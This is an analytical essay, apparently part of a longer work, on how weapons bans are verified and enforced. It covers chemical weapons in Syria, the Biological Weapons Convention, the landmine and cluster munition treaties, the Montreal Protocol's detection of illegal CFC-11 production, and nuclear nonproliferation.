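On 21 August 2013 Syrian government forces fired rockets filled with sarin into Ghouta, a group of Damascus suburbs. Asharq Al-Awsat's *«حظر الأسلحة الكيميائية» تشيد بدور دمشق في التخلص من إرث برنامج الأسد* (2026) puts the death toll at more than 1,400 civilians, most of them women and children, though some estimates are much lower. The United States threatened air strikes. Within weeks President Bashar al-Assad's government joined the Chemical Weapons Convention and declared about 1,300 tonnes of chemicals, which ships carried out of the country in 2014 for destruction.

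The declaration was false. OPCW investigators later established that government forces went on using sarin and chlorine, and that the Islamic State group used mustard gas. Defence24's *Assad's chemical legacy* argues that the 2013 process relieved the international pressure on Syria without revealing the full programme. Both points are true, but the process still removed 1,300 tonnes of poison from a ​country in civil war, which is a large amount. The OPCW's latest attribution report, from January 2026, gives some idea of what attacks were still possible. It found reasonable grounds to believe that on 1 October 2016 a helicopter of Syria's Tiger Forces dropped at least one pressurised cylinder on a cave system at Kafr Zeita, injuring 35 people and affecting dozens more. One attack proves little about the others, and sarin was used again in 2017. But no disarmament programme could have removed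 chlorine, a common industrial chemical that cities need to treat water.

Inspectors knew for years that something was wrong with Syria's declarations. From 2014 they compiled 26 issues that the declarations left unexplained, and OPCW's *Statement by the Director-General Under Agenda Item 6(C)* (2025) describes 11 years of obstruction by the former regime. By March 2026, Syria had resolved only seven of the 26, according to OPCW's *Opening Statement by the Director-General to the Executive Council* (2026). More than 100 locations may have been involved in the programme, and inspectors had visited 20 of them in the previous year.

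They made that much progress because Assad fell in December 2024 and the new government let them in. In May 2026 Syrian teams reported finding 54 aerial bombs like those Assad's air force dropped on Latamneh in 2017, 25 rockets or similar munitions like those used in Ghouta, and materials for making sarin. They had also detained 18 people, according to the official announcement reported in *Syria says Assad-era chemical weapons remnants found* (Karabacak, 2026). In August the OPCW verified the destruction of 42 bombs, which were empty. It was the first such destruction in Syria since 2014. OPCW members had suspended some of Syria's rights in the organisation in 2021 and restored them by October 2026.

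Evidence can disappear even when a government cooperates with inspectors. In 2025, former weapons experts told the OPCW that there were 75 undeclared gas cylinders at a base near Aleppo, and the OPCW asked the Syrian authorities to leave them in place. When inspectors arrived in January 2026, the cylinders were gone. Officials first said they did not know where they were, then said that somebody had removed them in December and that a local scrapyard had destroyed them. Inspectors found parts at the scrapyard that may have come from the cylinders.

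Syria shows that the single p in the inequality combines two kinds of detection. Inspectors were good at showing that the government's accounts did not add up, but they could not find the missing bombs while the government that had hidden them controlled the roads. The bombs were found only after the regime changed.

### Poisonings and tear gas

In 2017 the OPCW confirmed that Russia had destroyed its declared stockpile. The following March, a Novichok nerve agent poisoned the former Russian spy Sergei Skripal and his daughter in Salisbury. Dawn Sturgess, a local woman with no connection to them, later died from it. Britain blames Russian operatives. Britain's *Statement to the 31st Session of the Conference of the States Parties* (Department for Energy Security & Net Zero, November 2026) also says that a Novichok-type agent poisoned the Russian opposition leader Alexei Navalny in 2020 and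 that epibatidine, a toxin first found in a South American frog, very probably killed him in 2024. Russia denies involvement in all of these cases.

Britain, France, Germany, the Netherlands and Sweden announced the epibatidine finding in February 2026, after their own laboratories had tested samples from Navalny's body. The OPCW's head replied that a poison used to kill is a chemical weapon whether it comes from a frog or a laboratory, which applies the convention's definition by purpose. He added that epibatidine is more toxic than VX, one of the deadliest nerve agents. But the convention is badly suited to preventing assassinations. A killer needs only a few grams, an amount that inspections of factories and arsenals cannot rule out. A poisoning is also easier to deny than a shooting.

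The evidence from Ukraine concerns tear gas, a milder substance used on a much larger scale. The convention lets police use it on crowds but forbids armies to use it as a method of warfare, which Scharre and Lamberth call perverse. The usual defence of the rule is that soldiers in a cloud of gas cannot tell which gas it is and may reply with something worse. According to The Kyiv Independent's *UN watchdog confirms riot control agent used on Ukraine battlefield*, Russian drones drop gas grenades into trenches and dugouts to drive soldiers into the open, where drones and artillery can kill them.

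The official findings have come slowly. In May 2024 the OPCW considered the accusations that Russia and Ukraine had made against each other insufficiently substantiated. That November two of its designated laboratories found CS, a common tear gas, in a grenade and in soil from a Ukrainian trench. The OPCW did not identify who had used the gas, although some headlines suggested that it had, among them Chemistry World's *OPCW confirms Russia likely used riot control agent CS gas in Ukraine*. By March 2026 the OPCW had made three visits to Ukraine and confirmed CS in several cases. The United States and Britain also accuse Russia of using chloropicrin, a choking agent, which would be a more serious breach.

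The first detailed case against the Russian military came in November 2026, from an investigation that Ukraine ran with OPCW assistance. It covers a single attack, near the village of Illinka on 20 September 2024. According to UNN's *Ukraine has submitted to the States Parties to the Convention the results*, the investigation found that a Russian state enterprise mass-produces this type of grenade and sends it through a military arsenal to units at the front. *Investigation concludes Russia used tear gas against Ukrainian troops* (Quell, 2026) reports Ukraine's wider count of 14,000 incidents, 3,000 of which left soldiers needing medical care.

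Those totals come from one side in the war, and nobody has independently checked more than a handful of the incidents. The Illinka case is stronger because, although Ukraine conducted the inquiry, the OPCW confirmed the chemical and told members that the procedures met its standards. Russia has denied using illegal munitions and accuses Ukraine of using them. On 25 November, 34 countries and the European Union demanded that Russia stop and that the OPCW identify those responsible, according to The Straits Times' *Dozens of countries call on Russia to halt alleged use*.

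The OPCW cannot name the users of chemical weapons on its own authority. In 2018 its members gave it the job of naming perpetrators in Syria, and its head told them in March 2026 that they would have to decide on any other country case by case. He described a similar obstacle in Sudan, where there are serious allegations of chemical attacks in the civil war but no member has sent a sufficiently substantiated request to investigate. Somebody is therefore almost certain to detect gas in a modern war, but an international body is much less likely to name the user, and governments that are reluctant to act can wait until one does.

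### A ban without inspectors

The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 was the first multilateral treaty to ban a whole class of weapons of mass destruction. It forbids members to develop, produce or stockpile germs and toxins for hostile purposes, but it created no inspectorate. A member that suspects another of breaking the treaty may complain to the UN Security Council, where the Soviet Union had a veto.

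The Soviet Union was building up its second generation of biological weapons when it signed the Biological Weapons Convention. The programme employed tens of thousands of people at its height, many of them in institutes that appeared to do civilian research, and continued into the 1990s. In April 1979 anthrax spores escaped from a military laboratory in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 60 people downwind. Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat. The United States said publicly that it suspected a leak from the laboratory, but it had no right to inspect the site, and respected American scientists found the Soviet explanation plausible. Western governments learned the size of the programme only after a senior scientist, Vladimir Pasechnik, defected to Britain in 1989. In 1992 President Boris Yeltsin acknowledged that the military had caused the outbreak.

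The inequality makes this violation unsurprising. The chance of proof was low, and so was the likely penalty, because the accused could block any response. The treaty may even have increased the gain from cheating, since the United States had given up its own biological weapons in 1969 and a successful cheat would have had few rivals with such weapons.

Inspectors might not have found everything. Syria hid bombs from them for a decade, and a biological programme is easier to conceal than a chemical one because a laboratory can quickly destroy its cultures and grow them again later. But inspectors in Syria established within about a year that the declaration was unreliable, and they kept the question open until someone could answer it. At Sverdlovsk, an inspector with access to hospital records and wind data could have learned a great deal. When American and Russian scientists studied this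 evidence in the 1990s, they found that most of the victims had lived or worked along a narrow line that led back to the laboratory.

The worst known violation of either treaty, the Soviet biological weapons programme, killed mainly Soviet citizens, because the Soviet Union never used the weapons in war. It is hard to give the convention much credit for that restraint, since facing an enemy with nuclear weapons was reason enough to hold back. The convention more plausibly influenced the many smaller states that never started a programme, but most of them may never have wanted one.

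### A taboo, or a bad weapon?

In *The Chemical Weapons Taboo* (1997), the political scientist Richard Price made the best-known case that stigma discourages the use of gas. He argues that fear of retaliation cannot explain why gas in particular became unacceptable, because armies keep using other weapons that also invite retaliation. He traces the taboo partly to historical accident. Delegates in 1899 condemned gas shells before anyone had a useful one, so gas was already considered illegitimate when the First World War began, as poison had been for much longer. Governments later treated the refusal to use gas as part of being civilised, and many officers disliked gas because they thought it a dishonourable way to kill.

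The rival explanation is that modern armies have little use for gas. It drifts with the wind, harms the side that releases it, and does little to troops with masks. On this view, states found it easy to renounce a weapon they didn't want, and moral objections followed the military judgment. Most of the record fits this explanation. Gas failed to decide battles in the First World War and stayed in storage when both sides had it in the Second. It was used again in Ethiopia, China, Yemen, Iran and Syria, where the victims had neither masks nor gas.

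Scharre and Lamberth lean towards military usefulness as the explanation for why so few states use gas, but they do not think it explains everything. The threat of gas forces an enemy to fight in masks, which make it harder to see, breathe and shoot straight. If military value were all that counted, they argue, far more states would use gas. The United States considered using it in the planned invasion of Japan in 1945, when Germany had surrendered and Japan could do little to retaliate against American cities. That would have been the best test of whether the taboo could restrain a great power that had something to gain, but the war ended before anyone had to decide.

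Both sides can cite Syria as evidence. Supporters of the low-usefulness view can argue that Assad used gas because it worked, for example by driving people out of cellars and caves that bombs could not reach, and that revulsion did not stop him. Supporters of the taboo can point out that he never defended using gas. His government denied every attack, joined the convention and gave up most of its known stock, and his Russian allies disputed the facts of the attacks but did not challenge the ban.

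Denial alone is poor evidence of stigma, since a government may deny using gas out of fear of punishment rather than shame. Other governments' responses are better evidence. Assad's forces killed far more people with shells, barrel bombs and torture than with gas, yet the gas attacks led the United States to threaten strikes in 2013 and to carry them out in 2017 and 2018. The usefulness of gas to armies cannot explain why outsiders responded more forcefully to the smaller number of deaths. Stigma can, and it makes c larger in the inequality. This supports a modest version of Price's argument, in which the taboo influences the people who might punish a dictator more than it influences the dictator's conscience.

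Tear gas in Ukraine may be a harder test of the ban. Drones have made gas somewhat more useful, because a small canister only has to empty a trench for a minute if another drone is waiting above. If the ban has held because gas was not very useful, other armies will copy the tactic and some may try deadlier agents. If the taboo is strong, they will avoid the tactic even where it works. The Russian government still denies the attacks, as one would expect if there is a taboo. But Quell reports that the investigators of the Illinka attack found a video of the falling grenade on a pro-Russian Telegram channel, where somebody had apparently posted it without embarrassment.

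## Bans with holdouts, cheats and departures: landmines, cluster munitions and CFCs

Russia denies using tear gas in Ukraine. It has less reason to deny laying antipersonnel mines there, because it never joined the 1997 treaty that bans them. Ukraine joined the treaty but now uses the mines too. Five other countries that border Russia left the treaty between December 2025 and February 2026.

Every country joined the ban on CFCs, gases that destroy the ozone layer, but in the 2010s factories in China secretly broke it on a large scale. Scientists noticed the extra gas in the air, and within about two years of their announcement most of these emissions had stopped.

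### A treaty without the great powers

An antipersonnel mine explodes under whoever steps on it, often long after the war is over. Project Ploughshares notes that the 1980 rules on the use of mines had limited support and that states observed them poorly. When governments met in the mid-1990s to strengthen the rules, they had to decide by consensus, as the talks on autonomous weapons do now, so any one government could block a decision. They agreed on modest new limits, and a frustrated Austrian diplomat drafted a complete ban himself.

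In October 1996 Canada invited 50 governments to Ottawa to discuss a ban on landmines. At the end of the meeting Canada's foreign minister, Lloyd Axworthy, asked them to come back and sign a treaty within fourteen months. According to Global Rift's *The Ottawa Treaty at 29* (2026), a self-published history, the plan was designed to bypass the UN's consensus process. The International Campaign to Ban Landmines and the Red Cross worked with a core group of mostly small and middle-sized states, including Austria, Norway, Mexico and South Africa.

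Governments negotiated the final text of the landmine ban in Oslo in September 1997, under rules that allowed a two-thirds majority to adopt it. The United States asked for more time and an exception for the Korean border, and did not sign after the others refused. In the earlier forum, which required consensus, the same request would probably have led to either an exception or no treaty. In December 122 countries signed, but Russia and China did not. The campaigners obtained a much stricter rule by accepting that the countries whose armies mattered most would not join.

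The treaty allows no reservations, so a government cannot join while exempting itself from a clause. Its negotiators put the exceptions into the definition. They defined an antipersonnel mine as one designed to explode from the presence, proximity or contact of a person. Mines designed for vehicles therefore remain legal, even if they have a device that detonates them when somebody tries to move them. Mines that a soldier fires by remote control also remain legal, because the victim doesn't trigger them.

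The Convention on Cluster Munitions, which governments adopted in Dublin in 2008, works in the same way. A cluster munition scatters small bombs over a wide area, and those that fail to explode go on killing people as mines do. The ban covers weapons that release explosive bomblets of less than 20 kilograms each. But it leaves out any weapon that meets five conditions at once:

- it contains fewer than ten bomblets;
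- each bomblet weighs more than 4 kilograms;
- each can detect and attack a single target;
- each has an electronic self-destruct mechanism;
- each also has an electronic feature that deactivates it.

Some European artillery shells that release two sensor-guided bomblets against tanks pass this test.

Like the ban on expanding bullets, these exceptions depend on the weapon's design, so soldiers in the field do not have to make any judgment. They also helped bring in states that would not have given up their anti-tank weapons.

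### What the mine ban has changed

Landmine Monitor (2025), the yearly report of the International Campaign to Ban Landmines, counts 94 treaty members that have destroyed their stocks, more than 55 million mines. According to Global Rift, the 2026 edition repeats the figure and finds that 32 members have cleared every known minefield on their territory. Croatia was the latest, in March 2026. The treaty can't be credited with keeping all 55 million mines out of the ground, since armies would have scrapped some old mines anyway and would never have laid many of the others. Even so, as with gas, a country without stocks cannot quickly start using the weapon again.

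The treaty now has 162 members, and 35 states remain outside. The Marshall Islands and Tonga joined in 2025, and Lebanon joined in 2026, during a conflict. The 2026 edition reports new mine use by four states outside the treaty, namely Russia, Myanmar, Iran and North Korea. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Global land mine casualties hit a 5-year high* (2026), it also cites evidence from the investigative group Bellingcat that the United States, which is also outside the treaty, may have dropped mines in Iran. Armed groups, which cannot join a treaty between states, laid mines in twelve countries.

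Global Rift argues that the treaty shamed even the major holdouts into largely avoiding mines for years. That is plausible, but the best-known American restraint, a moratorium on mine exports, dates from 1992, five years before the treaty. The public campaign may deserve credit for both. The United States appeared to abandon the moratorium in late 2024, when it announced two transfers of mines to Ukraine.

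Casualties have risen for three years in a row. The Russian news site The Insider reports 7,093 people killed or injured in 2020, about 4,700 in 2022 and 6,929 in 2025. Human Rights Watch's *Landmines* (2026) links the latest total to new use, production and acquisition of mines. New use contributes, but it explains little of the most recent increase. The world total rose by 650 between 2024 and 2025, and Syria's alone rose by 587, from 1,015 to 1,602, largely because refugees went home to land that was already contaminated. Myanmar, which like Syria does not belong to the treaty, had the most casualties at 1,891, down from the 2,029 reported a year earlier.

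The totals also include people hurt by unexploded shells and other leftovers of war, which the mine ban does not cover. Casualties from factory-made antipersonnel mines, the weapon the treaty was meant to eliminate, are a more relevant measure. They tripled between 2020 and 2024 to 1,540, the most since 2011.

### Five departures and a suspension

A government may leave the mine treaty by giving six months' notice and explaining why. None did so until 2025, when the United Nations circulated notices from five governments (*Estonia*, 2025; *Latvia*, 2025; *Lithuania*, 2025; *Finland*, 2025; *Poland*, 2025).

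| Country | Notice given | Left the treaty | Reason given |
|---|---|---|---|
| Estonia | 27 June 2025 | 27 December 2025 | Russia's war is an existential threat to its neighbours, and mines could help to slow an invasion |
| Latvia | 27 June 2025 | 27 December 2025 | Mines add to its defences in a way that alternatives cannot replace |
| Lithuania | 27 June 2025 | 27 December 2025 | A fundamental change in regional security |
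| Finland | 10 July 2025 | 10 January 2026 | It must be ready for long, large-scale war |
| Poland | 20 August 2025 | 20 February 2026 | The aggression of Russia and Belarus |

Some of these countries intend to acquire mines in large numbers. Poland plans to acquire almost 15 million antipersonnel mines, equal to more than a quarter of the total that the treaty's members have destroyed. Finland plans to begin producing a million in 2028, according to The National's *Landmine casualties hit five-year high as refugees return to Syria* (2026). On the day Poland left the treaty, its deputy defence minister told the Associated Press (2026) that it would use the mines to defend its eastern border.

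Countries leaving the landmine ban argue that disarmament must be reciprocal. "Effective disarmament cannot be one-sided," Poland told the other members while Russia was rearming and mining Ukraine. Tamar Gabelnick, who directs the campaign against landmines, replies that governments want to show voters they are doing something. She points out that the war in Ukraine now centers on drones, which mines cannot stop.

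Her objection goes too far, because Russia still has to send soldiers to take ground. But even under the treaty, the departing countries could lay mines against vehicles, and their soldiers could fire directional mines by remote control. Leaving mainly gives them a way to stop infantry from crossing a minefield or clearing it by hand. It is uncertain how much that adds in a war full of drones, and Estonia calls the military value of the mines an "assumption" in its own notice.

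The treaty's exit clause may have encouraged them to leave early. If a country is at war when its six-month notice period ends, its withdrawal takes effect only when the war ends. This keeps the ban in force when armies are most tempted to break it, but it also means that a government that fears an invasion and thinks it might need mines to resist it has to leave while still at peace. Leaving together probably made it easier too. The defence ministers of Poland and the three Baltic states recommended withdrawal in a joint statement in March 2025, so no country had to face the criticism alone.

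In July 2025 Ukraine announced that it was suspending the mine ban treaty. Its notice, which the United Nations circulated as *Ukraine* (2025), cited the Vienna Convention, the general law of treaties. The other members concluded that the mine treaty doesn't allow suspension and that Ukraine is still bound, according to TASS's *Kiev produces, uses prohibited mines in breach of its commitments*. TASS is a Russian state news agency with an obvious interest in the matter, but the Associated Press also says that the treaty doesn't allow suspension. Ukraine was already in breach, having failed to destroy more than 3 million old mines by its 2010 deadline. Its forces now also use new mines, some of them 3D-printed and dropped from drones.

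Lithuania had already become the first country to withdraw from the cluster munitions treaty, giving notice in September 2024 and leaving in March 2025. In its notice (*Lithuania*, 2024), it said it had signed in 2008 to set an example for the region and had hoped the other states there would follow. Estonia, Latvia, Finland and Poland never joined, and neither did Russia, so the treaty bound Lithuania but not its likely enemy or the allies most likely to fight beside it.

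### How the ban on CFCs works

Chlorofluorocarbons, or CFCs, once cooled refrigerators, propelled hairspray and expanded insulating foam. They are harmless at ground level, but they drift into the upper atmosphere, where sunlight breaks them apart and releases chlorine. The chlorine destroys ozone, which shields the earth from ultraviolet light. In 1985 British scientists reported that much of the ozone over Antarctica was disappearing each spring. Two years later governments agreed the Montreal Protocol.

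At first the Montreal Protocol only required members to freeze their use of the main CFCs and then halve it by the end of the century. As evidence of ozone damage mounted and the alternatives improved, members tightened the schedule. Rich countries had to stop making CFCs for almost all purposes by 1996, and developing countries by 2010.

Trade rules and a fund also made the schedule easier to accept. Members could not trade CFCs with countries outside the treaty, and they restricted imports of products containing CFCs, such as refrigerators. Each country that joined therefore left the remaining outsiders with fewer customers and suppliers. From 1990 a fund paid developing countries the extra cost of converting their factories, and has since spent more than $4 billion. China and India joined only after governments had agreed to create the fund.

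The third feature was a supply of substitutes, which let manufacturers obey the treaty and still sell refrigerators. DuPont, the largest producer of CFCs, was developing replacements by the late 1980s and could expect to sell them. The first substitutes still did some damage to ozone. Others did not harm ozone but warmed the climate, so the treaty's members have since agreed to limit those too.

Countries might have switched to substitutes even without the protocol. The economists James Murdoch and Todd Sandler argued in 1997 that the cuts of the late 1980s were largely voluntary, because many countries went further than the protocol then required. They may be right about those years, but developing countries seem less likely to have given up a cheap and useful chemical by 2010 without money, trade restrictions or a deadline. In a simulation by the NASA scientist Paul Newman and his colleagues,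 CFC production kept growing by 3 per cent a year and two-thirds of the world's ozone disappeared by 2065. The simulation assumes no other controls, so the treaty's own effect was probably smaller, though still very large.

### The case of the missing decline

Manufacturers used CFC-11 in foam. By 2010 countries were reporting almost no production, so emissions should have come only from old foam and appliances. Scientists can check this by measuring the atmosphere alone. It held roughly 5 to 6 million tonnes of CFC-11, and sunlight destroys nearly 2 per cent of that a year, or about 100,000 tonnes. If the total falls by only 50,000 tonnes in a year, new emissions must have replaced the other 50,000.

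Stephen Montzka and his colleagues, who measure the air for the American government at sites around the world, found that the decline in atmospheric CFC-11 slowed by about half after 2012. In *Nature* in 2018 they estimated that annual emissions had risen by 13,000 tonnes, give or take 5,000, to about 67,000. Changes in the winds could account for part of the slowdown. Demolition crews might also have been breaking up old foam faster, but the rate would have had to rise implausibly. The difference in concentration between the northern and southern hemispheres had grown, which pointed to a new source in the north. In Hawaii, air rich in CFC-11 also contained other industrial gases typical of eastern Asia. Most likely, somebody had started making CFC-11 again.

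Investigators from the Environmental Investigation Agency, a campaign group, contacted Chinese foam makers in 2018, and 18 companies in ten provinces admitted to using CFC-11. It was cheap and made good foam. The legal substitute also damages ozone, so China was starting to phase it out, and it was becoming scarcer.

Those admissions could not establish how much gas was involved. In a 2019 paper in *Nature*, Matthew Rigby and his colleagues used stations on the South Korean island of Jeju and the Japanese island of Hateruma, where the wind sometimes blows from China, to record jumps in the concentration of CFC-11. They then used weather models to work out where the air had been. Emissions from eastern China were about 7,000 tonnes a year higher in 2014–2017 than in 2008–2012, and most of the increase came from around the provinces of Shandong and Hebei. That explained at least 40 to 60 per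 cent of the global rise. The rest may also have come from China or from elsewhere, but too few stations were close enough to other industrial regions to tell.

China disputed the scale of the problem but inspected foam makers, shut down illegal plants and began building its own monitoring network. Global emissions then fell by about 18,000 tonnes between 2018 and 2019, to roughly 52,000 tonnes, close to the level before the rise. Emissions from eastern China fell to about 5,000 tonnes, below their 2008–2012 level. The timing strongly suggests that exposure and enforcement ended most of the illegal production, although foam made with the gas will keep leaking it for decades.

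### Why one ban recovered and the other lost members

Substitutes reduce the gain from breaking a rule. A foam maker that went back to legal chemicals lost some profit, while a government that believes nothing else can replace landmines, as Latvia's does, might lose territory by complying with a ban.

Independent detection mattered a great deal for CFC-11. The gas mixes into air that anyone can sample, so no inspector had to enter a Chinese factory, and the usual worry that inspections will expose other secrets did not arise. Detection cannot explain what happened to the mine ban, because five governments announced that they were leaving and Ukrainian makers of drone-dropped mines posted pictures of the mines on social media.

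A more important difference is who wanted to break the rule. The CFC-11 came from private companies that were breaking Chinese law as well as the treaty. Beijing had taken $150 million from the fund to close its CFC factories, and it could enforce the ban by hurting some foam makers, without giving up anything it wanted for itself. In the case of the mine ban, the governments that left wanted the weapons, and their enemy had never accepted the ban. More monitoring would not have changed their minds, and leaving did not threaten their foreign trade.

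A security threat on the border does not by itself determine whether a country belongs to the mine treaty, however. Norway also borders Russia and has stayed in, although its border is far shorter than Finland's. Lebanon joined while fighting continued around it. The threat from Russia made leaving attractive, but governments still had to decide how valuable mines were to them and how much criticism they would face. Five neighbours, acting together, evidently decided that mines were worth the criticism.

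## How the nuclear club keeps its membership small

Unlike the landmine treaty, under which all members give up the same weapon, the rules on nuclear weapons are openly unequal. Five countries may keep the bomb, four others have it in spite of the rules, and nearly everyone else has promised never to acquire it. Governments first considered a more equal arrangement. In 1946 the United States proposed that no country should have atomic weapons and that a United Nations agency should own the materials for making them.

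### The plan for international ownership

The idea came from a group of consultants led by the physicist J. Robert Oppenheimer, who had directed the laboratory that designed the bomb. Historians call their report the Acheson–Lilienthal Plan, after the two officials who oversaw it. The consultants did not believe that inspectors alone could stop governments from secretly making bombs. *International Control of Powerful Technology* (Zaidi and Dafoe, 2021) describes their alternative, an Atomic Development Authority that would own the world's uranium from the mine onwards and run every plant that could serve a weapons programme. It would spread these plants among countries so that no country would gain a decisive lead if the arrangement collapsed. Governments could still run power stations using "denatured" fuel that was supposed to be useless for bombs, but such fuel later turned out to be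 technically impossible.

The plan would have given inspectors an unusually simple rule to check. Any uranium plant under national control would have been a violation, so inspectors would not have had to judge whether its purpose was peaceful. According to Los Alamos National Laboratory, the consultants relied on openness and cooperation rather than immediate punishment.

President Truman chose the financier Bernard Baruch to present the plan, but Baruch refused to be a "messenger boy" and rewrote it. In a speech on 14 June 1946, he told the UN's atomic energy commission that it faced "a choice between the quick and the dead" (quoted in Williams 2005). Under his version, violators would face swift punishment, possibly including atomic attack, and the great powers would lose their veto in atomic matters. The Soviet Union would have to begin by opening its uranium resources to a survey, while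 the United States would keep its bombs until the final stage.

Five days later the Soviet delegate, Andrei Gromyko, proposed the opposite order, in which countries would first ban atomic weapons and destroy them within three months. Each government would punish its own violators, and the veto would stay. In December ten of the commission's twelve members voted for the American plan. The Soviet Union and Poland abstained, which everyone understood as a veto.

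Much of the dispute was about who had to go first. Truman's commerce secretary, Henry Wallace, complained that the Soviet Union had only two bargaining advantages, American ignorance of its atomic research and of its uranium. Baruch was asking it to reveal both before the United States decided whether to go ahead. If the Americans had then walked out, they would have known what to target and kept all their bombs. Under Gromyko's proposal, the Americans would have disarmed before anyone could check what the Soviet Union was building. This is an extreme form of Coe and Vaynman's trade-off between transparency and security, because only one side had the bomb.

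Baruch fought hardest over the Security Council veto, though it mattered much less than other issues. His critics pointed out that if a great power defied the agreement, the others could go to war with or without a Council vote.

Zaidi and Dafoe conclude that better diplomacy would probably not have saved the plan. Stalin was committed to building a bomb and would not tolerate foreign inspectors. Many American officials wanted to keep their monopoly and expected it to last. General Leslie Groves, who had run the American bomb project, compared Soviet industry to an oxcart and American industry to an automobile. By the middle of 1946, both governments were negotiating mainly for propaganda. Historians know far less about the Soviet side, but Gromyko said forty years later that he was certain Stalin would not have given up his bomb.

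The United States relied on secrecy and on buying up the world's high-grade uranium to keep other countries from building the bomb. The Soviet Union tested one in August 1949, years earlier than most American officials expected. Britain followed in 1952, France in 1960 and China in 1964.

### Fissile material

The basic physics of the bomb was already public in 1945, and no government has been able to make it secret again. The *fissile material* that sustains the explosion, either highly enriched uranium or plutonium, is much easier to control because making enough of it takes large, specialised plants.

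Only about 7 in every 1,000 atoms of natural uranium are uranium-235, the fissile kind. Enrichment raises this share by removing other atoms. If a plant starts with 1,000 atoms and loses no uranium-235, 175 atoms are left at 4 per cent enrichment, roughly the level of power station fuel. At 20 per cent there are 35, at 60 per cent about 12, and at 90 per cent, the usual level for weapons, about 8. Most of the work is done at low enrichment levels. By the standard formula for enrichment work, a plant has done about three-quarters of the work for a bomb when it reaches 4 per cent enrichment, and about 98 per cent of it when it reaches 60 per cent enrichment.

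A country that can enrich uranium for reactor fuel can also make material for weapons by running the same machines for longer. Plutonium, which can also be used in weapons, forms in the fuel of any ordinary reactor, but a government that wants it has to separate it chemically from the intensely radioactive spent fuel.

### The bargain and its inspectors

The Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), which opened for signature in 1968 and took effect in 1970, defines nuclear-weapon states as those that had exploded a nuclear device before 1 January 1967: the United States, the Soviet Union (now Russia), Britain, France and China. These five promise not to help others get the bomb. All other members promise not to acquire it and to accept inspections. In return they get access to civilian nuclear technology and a promise, in Article VI, that all members will negotiate in good faith towards nuclear disarmament.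 A member may leave on three months' notice if extraordinary events threaten its supreme interests.

The inspectors work for the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) in Vienna, and their basic method resembles an audit. A government declares how much nuclear material it has and where, and inspectors check the figures with measurements, seals and cameras. They use two numbers to decide how carefully to look. A *significant quantity* is roughly the amount from which somebody might be able to make one bomb, allowing for losses during production. The *detection goal* is the time within which inspectors aim to discover that such an amount is missing, and it depends on how quickly a government could turn the material into weapon parts.

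| Material | Significant quantity | Estimated time to make weapon parts | Detection goal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separated plutonium | 8 kg | Days to weeks | 1 month |
| Uranium enriched to 20 per cent or more | 25 kg of uranium-235 | Days to weeks | 1 month |
| Plutonium in spent fuel | 8 kg | 1–3 months | 3 months |
| Uranium enriched to less than 20 per cent | 75 kg of uranium-235 | 3–12 months | 1 year |

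Critics consider the quantities too generous, since the Nagasaki bomb contained only about 6 kg of plutonium and a skilled designer might need less. The goals are also hard to meet in the largest plants. If a plant separates 8,000 kg of plutonium a year and inspectors can measure it to within 1 per cent, their uncertainty is 80 kg, or ten significant quantities. They have to compensate with cameras and frequent visits. With the most dangerous materials, a government that moved fast could also make its weapon parts before the month was over.

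A more serious gap appeared in 1991. Iraq belonged to the treaty and passed its inspections, but after the Gulf War inspectors discovered that it had been working on enrichment in undeclared buildings, some of them on a site they regularly visited. Their earlier audits of the declared material had been correct. The IAEA responded with the Additional Protocol of 1997, which gives inspectors more information and wider access. More than 140 countries have brought it into force, but it is voluntary.

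### Suppliers, sanctions and allies

In 1974 India tested a nuclear explosive made with plutonium from a research reactor that Canada had supplied for peaceful purposes. India called the test a peaceful explosion. The main exporters began meeting the next year and became the Nuclear Suppliers Group, which now has 48 members. They keep a list of equipment and materials, and each government agrees to license exports of these only if the buyer accepts safeguards. A second list covers goods that also have non-nuclear uses, such as certain machine tools. The group has no treaty and no power to punish members. Later supplier groups for missiles and other technologies work in much the same way.

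An analysis from Harvard's Belfer Center explains why this gives suppliers so much influence. Few countries export power reactors, and all of them are members of the group. The most common type of reactor needs enriched uranium, which most owners buy from a handful of suppliers. A government may start a nuclear energy programme to get closer to a bomb, then find that its suppliers could shut down part of its electricity supply.

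Miller (2017), in *Why Nuclear Energy Programs Rarely Lead to Proliferation*, accepts that energy programmes make countries more capable of building weapons, but argues that they also make a secret weapons programme easier to detect and sanctions more expensive for the country. In the inequality for cheating on the gas ban, g < p × c, where g is the gain from cheating, energy programmes therefore raise both the chance of detection p and the loss from exposure c. This weakens the criticism that the treaty's offer of civilian technology encourages weapons programmes.

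Much of the club's power comes from the United States. Bell et al. (2023) list alliances, arms sales, troop deployments and economic sanctions among the means the United States has used to keep both adversaries and friends from getting the bomb, and note that many of these means were new to American foreign policy. An alliance makes a country less likely to want its own bomb, and it gives the United States something to withhold if the country tries to build one.

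In the 1970s, South Korea feared that American troops would leave. It ran a secret nuclear weapons programme and arranged to buy a plutonium separation plant from France. The United States warned that the purchase would put its whole relationship with South Korea at risk, including the military alliance, and South Korea cancelled it in 1976. American pressure also stopped nuclear weapons work in Taiwan in the 1970s, and again in 1988 after a senior scientist defected and described the work.

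But promises of protection are only as reliable as the countries that make them. France built its bomb while in NATO, partly because President de Gaulle doubted that the United States would risk New York to save Paris. In the 1990s, Ukraine gave up the Soviet nuclear weapons on its soil, most of which it did not independently control, in exchange for assurances from Russia, the United States and Britain that they would respect its borders. Russia's invasions in 2014 and 2022 made such assurances look much less valuable.

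Threats need assurances as well. CNAS (2019), an American research organisation, points out that sanctions deter a government only if it expects to escape them by staying out of trouble, and argues that American conduct towards Iraq, North Korea, Iran and Libya has undermined this expectation. As an invented example, suppose a government would lose 50 if foreign powers attacked or isolated it, and the chance of this is 90 per cent if it builds a bomb. If it would be safe without a bomb, building one adds 45 to its expected loss. If it faces a 40 per cent chance of the same treatment even without a bomb, it already expects to lose 20, so building one adds only 25. A bomb worth 30 to that government is not worth building in the first case but is in the second, although the threat is just as severe.

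### The forecasts and the count

In March 1963 President Kennedy said he could imagine a world in the 1970s with 15, 20 or 25 nuclear powers. There were four at the time. By 1980 there were about seven, and today there are nine: the five recognised by the Non-Proliferation Treaty, plus India, Pakistan, Israel and North Korea. South Africa built six bombs and dismantled them before it joined the treaty in 1991.

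The club does not account for the whole difference between 25 and nine. Kennedy was describing a possibility, not the most likely outcome, while arguing for a treaty to ban nuclear tests. Official forecasts in those years also focused on which countries would be able to build a bomb, and many countries that could build one did not want to. Canada had helped with the wartime project but never started its own bomb programme. Sweden started one but had largely abandoned it by the time it signed the NPT in 1968.

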